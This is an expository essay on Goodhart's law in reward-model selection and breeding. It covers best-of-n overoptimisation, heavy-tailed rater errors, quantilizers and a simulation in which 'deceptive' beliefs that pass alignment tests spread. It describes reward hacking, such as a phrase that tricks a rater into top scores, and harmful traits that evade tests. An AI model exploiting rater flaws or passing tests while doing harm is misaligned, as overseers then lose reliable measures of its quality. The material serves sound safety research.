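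The correlation between proxy and target falls among the answers that selection keeps. Selection on the proxy score can't reduce the variance in target value among answers with the same score, which is 0.25. After one round of best-of-4, the variance of the proxy score is 0.49, the variance of the target is 0.49/4 + 0.25 = 0.37, and the correlation is 0.57. After ten rounds, the correlation is 0.24. A developer who compared the rater with human judgments on the selected answers might conclude that the rater had got worse, although the target still rises half as much as the proxy score.

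*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it for control. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four types, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. *Regressional* Goodhart is the loss from noise just described, and the winner's curse is the same effect in a single candidate's score. In *extremal* Goodhart, the relationship between proxy and target changes at extreme values. In *causal* Goodhart, changing the proxy has no effect on the target, because something else made them vary together. In *adversarial* Goodhart, somebody games the measure.

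Normally distributed noise that is independent of the target makes selection less effective but never reverses its effect. The target can fall while the proxy score rises only if the errors have a heavier tail than the target, or if the relationship between the target and the proxy changes as selection moves the population.

### Rare, enormous errors

One answer in 1,000 might contain a phrase that makes the rater give it a 10 regardless of quality. If the other scores follow the example above, almost nothing else scores that high, so best-of-n selects an answer with the phrase whenever one appears among the n draws. The table shows the result for repeated best-of-4 from a fixed model.

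| Rounds | Selected answers with the phrase | Mean target value | Mean target value without the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 6% | 1.10 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 23% | 1.09 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 64% | 0.58 | 1.62 |
| 6 | 98% | 0.03 | 1.81 |

The flaw does almost no harm in the first two rounds, when a developer would probably be checking the results most closely. After six rounds, the average answer is no better than an unselected one.

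*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the target isn't, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model, while its average target value stays no higher than the original's.

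Suppose an error exceeds x with probability 1/x², for any x above 1. One output in a million then has an error above 1,000. If a model produces outputs with errors that large 0.5% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by about 10 points at a KL divergence of 0.04 nats. If it instead produced errors above a million, but much more rarely, the same gain would require less than 0.0001 nats. If scores followed a standard normal distribution, a gain of 10 points would require 50 nats.

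Kwa and colleagues also consider a rule that keeps every output above a threshold, which is closer to what a breeder does. If the error is independent of the target and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the target, the average target value of the kept outputs returns to its original level as the threshold rises. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential, as a normal tail does, and the target has no upper limit, the average grows without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that when errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the target's, proxy and target are negatively correlated among the top scores.

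The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seem to have light tails. Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Its scores for random text were harder to classify. The researchers also searched directly for texts with extreme scores. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have required over 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03, so these texts were far too improbable, and their scores too low, to exploit in the way the theorem describes.

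This is reassuring about the two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested. But the favourable theorems also assume that the errors are independent of the target, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate that assumption. If a rater consistently overrates long answers and long answers tend to be worse, selecting on the rater's score can lower the target even when the errors are light-tailed.

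### Outside the range where the score was tested

A proxy can match the target closely on every answer a developer has seen and still fail on later ones. Suppose the proxy score is an answer's length L, in standard deviations from the average, and the answer's true quality is L − L²/6. Quality rises with length up to L = 3 and falls after that. Among the original answers, length and quality have a correlation of 0.97, and only about one or two in a thousand are above L = 3.

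The damage from extremal Goodhart depends on how far selection moves the population, which depends on what restores variation. Average quality starts at −0.17. Under repeated best-of-4 from a fixed model, it peaks at about 1.5 after four or five rounds and is still 0.9 after ten, because the gains in length have nearly stopped. A breeding population under the same selection rule raises the score more, but its average quality rises at first, then falls to 1.0 by the fifth generation and −3.9 by the tenth, far below where it started.

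*Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. A developer who knows how noisy a score is can use Bayes' rule to correct for the noise. But if none of the original answers lies beyond the point where the relationship between score and target changes, no calculation on those answers can show where that point is.

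### Reward models against a gold standard

Gao and colleagues measured how far developers can optimise a language model against a reward model before the target score falls. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the target and called its scores "gold". This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

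The gold score rose and then fell under both methods. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues interpret α as the initial gain left after regressional losses, and attribute most of β, which causes the decline, to extremal Goodhart. Larger proxy models had smaller β. The best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

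Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives the peak. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. If a best-of-n curve peaked at 5 nats, the best n would be about 400. Five rounds of best-of-4 would then bring the gain in gold score within 1% of its maximum, and ten rounds would leave it more than a third below the maximum.

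Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same scores, so KL divergence is a poor basis for comparing the two methods. Gao and colleagues found the two more alike at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds, using GPT-4's judgments as the target, that the curve fitted to reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

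Results for individual prompts vary a lot around the averages. One riddle asked what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 chose "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose an answer about a tornado, at −0.34, and best-of-30,000 chose one about a pothole, at 0.55. The gold model therefore scored the pothole answer higher than the correct one. It is only a proxy for human judgment, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out errors of this kind.

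### How much selection the data can support

Newer work asks how the best amount of selection depends on the reward model's training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that if target values are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, no method that uses M comparisons and a KL divergence of K nats can raise the target by more than

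$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of candidate answers relevant to a given prompt. The second limit holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. The developer learns nothing about any other answer, so selection can at best find the best relevant one among those 2M. The formula is nearly the same as the earlier bound for the best of N normal draws.

More data therefore raises the possible gain only slowly. If every answer is relevant, 600 comparisons allow a gain of up to 3.8 standard deviations, and 300,000 allow up to 5.2. The bound also implies that the useful KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the amount of data. For best-of-n, where KL divergence is roughly log n − 1, ten times as many comparisons can support about ten times as many draws, but the theory doesn't determine how many draws a given number of comparisons supports.

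Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and ran best-of-n up to n = 8,192 on 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance in the peak gold gain, a line in log M explained 99.0%, and a line in √M explained only 80%. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fit better than log M by a small but statistically significant margin. These results make slow, logarithmic growth very credible for artificial preferences, but nobody has yet repeated the test with human ones.

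Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that the target score changes direction at most once as n increases. A developer could therefore raise n until the target score stops improving. They propose an algorithm, HedgeTune, that finds this point from outputs with known proxy and target scores.

Their theorem covers any bounded, non-negative target, which is too general. For example, if the average target value at quantile u were u − 1.68u² + 0.82u³, best-of-n would raise the target up to n = 2, lower it until about n = 23 and then raise it slightly. The conclusion does hold if the average target value changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. This is plausible for many reward models but needs checking for each one.

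### Correlated responses in breeding

Selection can change traits that nobody measures, including the target. When breeders select on one trait, another often changes too because some of the same genes affect both. Breeders call this a *correlated response*.

Parents whose X scores exceed the population mean by S have, on average, breeding values for Y that differ from the mean by S × Cov(A_X, A_Y)/V_P, where A_X and A_Y are the breeding values for the two traits and V_P is the variance of the X scores. Their offspring inherit this difference. The response in X itself is S × V_A/V_P, where V_A is the variance of A_X, so dividing one by the other gives

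$$CR_Y = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A_X, A_Y)}{V_A}\,R_X$$

If both responses are measured in standard deviations of the breeding values, the fraction is simply the *genetic correlation* between the traits.

Many generations of selection on a score can greatly change a trait that is only weakly correlated with it. In the running example, ten generations of breeding raised the score by 8.6 standard deviations. A trait with a genetic correlation of −0.3 with the score would fall by 2.6 standard deviations if the correlation stayed constant. The average animal would then be lower in that trait than about 99.5% of the founders, even though genetic variation in the score accounted for only 9% of the trait's genetic variance at the start.

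The same arithmetic applies to best-of-n sampling from a fixed model. If answer length is linearly related to the reward, with a correlation of 0.3, ten rounds of best-of-4 lengthen the average answer by 1.5 standard deviations. The covariance that Soubki and colleagues used to track unrewarded traits describes this effect for a single training update.

Breeding meat chickens for faster growth has harmed their health. In Havenstein's side-by-side trial, mortality was about 70% higher in the fast-growing strain than in the unselected one. Both grew up under the same conditions, so the difference is largely genetic. Toby Knowles and colleagues (2008), in *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens*, assessed how 51,000 commercial birds in Britain walked. At an average age of 40 days, 27.6% walked poorly and 3.3% could hardly walk. The main risk factors were linked to the rate of growth. The survey had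 no unselected birds for comparison, so it can't show how much of the lameness came from breeding.

### The farm foxes

A Russian fox experiment is a famous example of correlated response, but it is weaker evidence. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes from fur farms, choosing only those that reacted most calmly to people. The foxes became tame, and some also had white patches, curled tails and floppy ears, like many dogs. Belyaev's colleague Lyudmila Trut reported how common these traits were in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). A white star on the face appeared in 12.4% of the tame foxes and 0.71% of other farm foxes, and a curled tail in 9.4% of the tame foxes and 0.83% of the others. Floppy ears, perhaps the best-known of these traits, were about as rare in the tame foxes (0.23%) as in the others (0.17%).

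Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) objected in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* that some of these traits predated the experiment. They traced the Russian foxes to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes for decades and some foxes already had white spots. Belyaev therefore did not start with a wild population.

The objection refutes the popular version of the story but doesn't rule out a correlated response. Selection usually works by making existing variants more common, as it did in the Illinois maize, so a trait can predate an experiment and still increase because of it. White stars were about 17 times as common in the tame foxes. Genes for tameness might have caused this, but so might drift, because the population came from a limited number of founders. Breeding several independent tame lines could help distinguish between the two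 explanations, since drift would rarely push the same trait in the same direction in every line.

### A simulated population of models

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, April 2026) applies the same idea to simulated AI models that people keep or discard according to an alignment test. Each model is a set of "beliefs", and each belief has two numbers: an alignment signal, which determines how well it does on the test, and a true value, which is its effect on the world. Models with higher test scores have more descendants, which copy their beliefs. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its signal is positive and its true value is negative.

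In the simplest version, the two numbers follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ. The starting share of deceptive beliefs is then

$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}$$

which gives 25% when the test is uninformative and 10% when ρ is 0.8. With an uninformative test, deceptive beliefs made up about 35% of the final population, because selection removed beliefs with negative signals and kept harmful and beneficial ones alike. With a perfect correlation, they disappeared.

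A later version drew beliefs from three clusters, one beneficial, one neutral and one deceptive. The deceptive cluster had the same average signal as the beneficial one, so the test could not separate the two. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs, the final share of deceptive beliefs was 32%. These figures are not directly comparable, because the 32% counts any belief with a positive signal and a negative value, and many neutral beliefs fit that description. If the other two clusters were equally common and the spread within each cluster was between 0.3 and 1, the share of deceptive beliefs counted this way rose from about a quarter to about a third.

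New variation raised the test score without improving the true value. Under strong selection, the average score rose from 0.70 to 0.96 when offspring could swap some inherited beliefs for random new ones. The true value in these runs was slightly negative, and lower under strong selection (−0.083) than under weak selection (−0.058).

The simulation contains no real AI models. Each belief has a fixed value, and the values are added together. "Deceptive" means only that a belief passes the test and does harm, not that a model intends to mislead anyone. The result supports the claim that harmful traits can spread in a population if they score as well as good ones on the test that decides which models people build on. It provides no evidence on how common such traits are in real models or how well current tests detect them.

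### Capping selection strength

A developer can cap selection by using fewer rounds, a smaller n or a limit on KL divergence. In the example with the flawed phrase, stopping after three rounds avoids nearly all the damage. But a cap also reduces the gain when the proxy is good. With normal errors only, stopping after five rounds instead of ten loses a third of the gain in the target. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects weaker optimisation as a general safety measure because it would limit an agent's planning everywhere, including where the reward is accurate.

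A cap on KL divergence can also fail to stop a model from exploiting heavy-tailed errors in the proxy. KL divergence is an average, so a model can make a very rare output thousands of times as likely while barely raising the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues also found that penalising KL divergence during reinforcement learning gave no better gold score at a given KL divergence than stopping early, although they warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

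Soft best-of-n, which chooses among the draws partly at random, also limits selection. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that with N draws, a temperature of 1/β and scores between 0 and 1, its KL divergence from the original model is at most

$$\log\frac{N}{1 + (N-1)e^{-\beta}}$$

When β is above zero, the smoothed procedure always stays less than β nats from the original model, so with β = 2 it stays within 2 nats even with a million draws. In experiments, this smoothing reduced over-optimisation most when the proxy was poor. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* proposes another variant of best-of-n that limits how far selection can favour unlikely outputs. This variant's guaranteed win rate doesn't decline as n grows.

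### Drawing from the top fraction

A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, chooses at random from the top-scoring fraction q of the original distribution. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines it by dividing the original probability of each output in that fraction by q and giving all other outputs probability zero. A developer can approximate a quantilizer with q = 1% by generating 1,000 answers and picking one of the ten best at random.

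A quantilizer makes no output more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the original model. If the original model's outputs cause an average harm of c, the quantilizer's cause an average of at most c/q, even if nobody knows which outputs are harmful. This limit blocks the exploit described for heavy-tailed errors, which made outputs with errors above 1,000 about 5,000 times as likely. With q = 1%, no output can become more than 100 times as likely.

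Best-of-100 has the same limit of 100 but makes less use of it. With the flawed phrase, drawing from the top 1% gives an average target value of 1.21, and best-of-100 gives 1.13. In both cases, about a tenth of the selected answers contain the phrase. A quantilizer limits the harm from such a flaw but does not find or remove it.

The guarantee weakens with repetition. If a developer retrains a model on the top quarter of its outputs and the training reproduces them exactly, the next round's top quarter is the top sixteenth of the original distribution. After ten rounds, an output can be more than a million times as likely as it was at the start, so a limit on each round separately gives little protection over many rounds. To limit the total change, the developer has to measure every round against the original model, which also caps the total gain. Mixing reference data into each round's training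 set can impose a similar limit.

### Refreshing the proxy

Retraining the reward model on new outputs addresses extremal Goodhart more directly, because it supplies labels in the region that selection has reached. In the retraining experiments described earlier, a fixed judge's correlation with the measured trait changed when the candidates changed, which is why a fixed judge can become unreliable.

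Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their reinforcement learning curve. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model for each, and if α and β stay the same, the final gold score is

$$d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

The extra gain is βd log k, so each additional stage adds less than the last. Going from one stage to two adds 0.69βd, and going from three to four adds 0.29βd. Refitting doesn't change α, so regressional losses stay the same.

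Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the effect of repeatedly retraining the reward model. They used a language model with 410 million parameters and a gold model with 7 billion. In each iteration, they collected gold preferences on the latest language model's answers to 1,000 prompts, trained a new reward model and then ran 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Over-optimisation shrank from one iteration to the next. For most methods, the gains became small after three iterations, and some over-optimisation remained after four.

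Reward models trained on the preferences from all iterations did much better than those trained on only the latest set or on a sample of constant size. Restarting each iteration from the original language model was reliable but limited how far the model could improve. Models that continued from the previous iteration often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. A new reward model can stop rewarding a flaw, but a language model whose answers have lost most of their variety may no longer produce better ones to select.

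New tests also have to be accurate. In Eicher's simulation, changing the tests to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the average true value by 0.06 when used alone. Raising the correlation between the test and the true value reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Changing tests, rising accuracy and new variation together reduced that share by 8.7 points and raised the true value by 0.12, with no clear change in test scores. Eicher did not test the three measures in pairs, so it is unclear from the simulation whether all three are necessary.

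Breeders update their proxy by adding the traits that have worsened, as dairy breeders did when they gave more weight to fertility. This works only for traits that somebody has thought to measure. A developer can likewise penalize overly long answers once people complain about them, but by then selection may have changed other traits that nobody is tracking.
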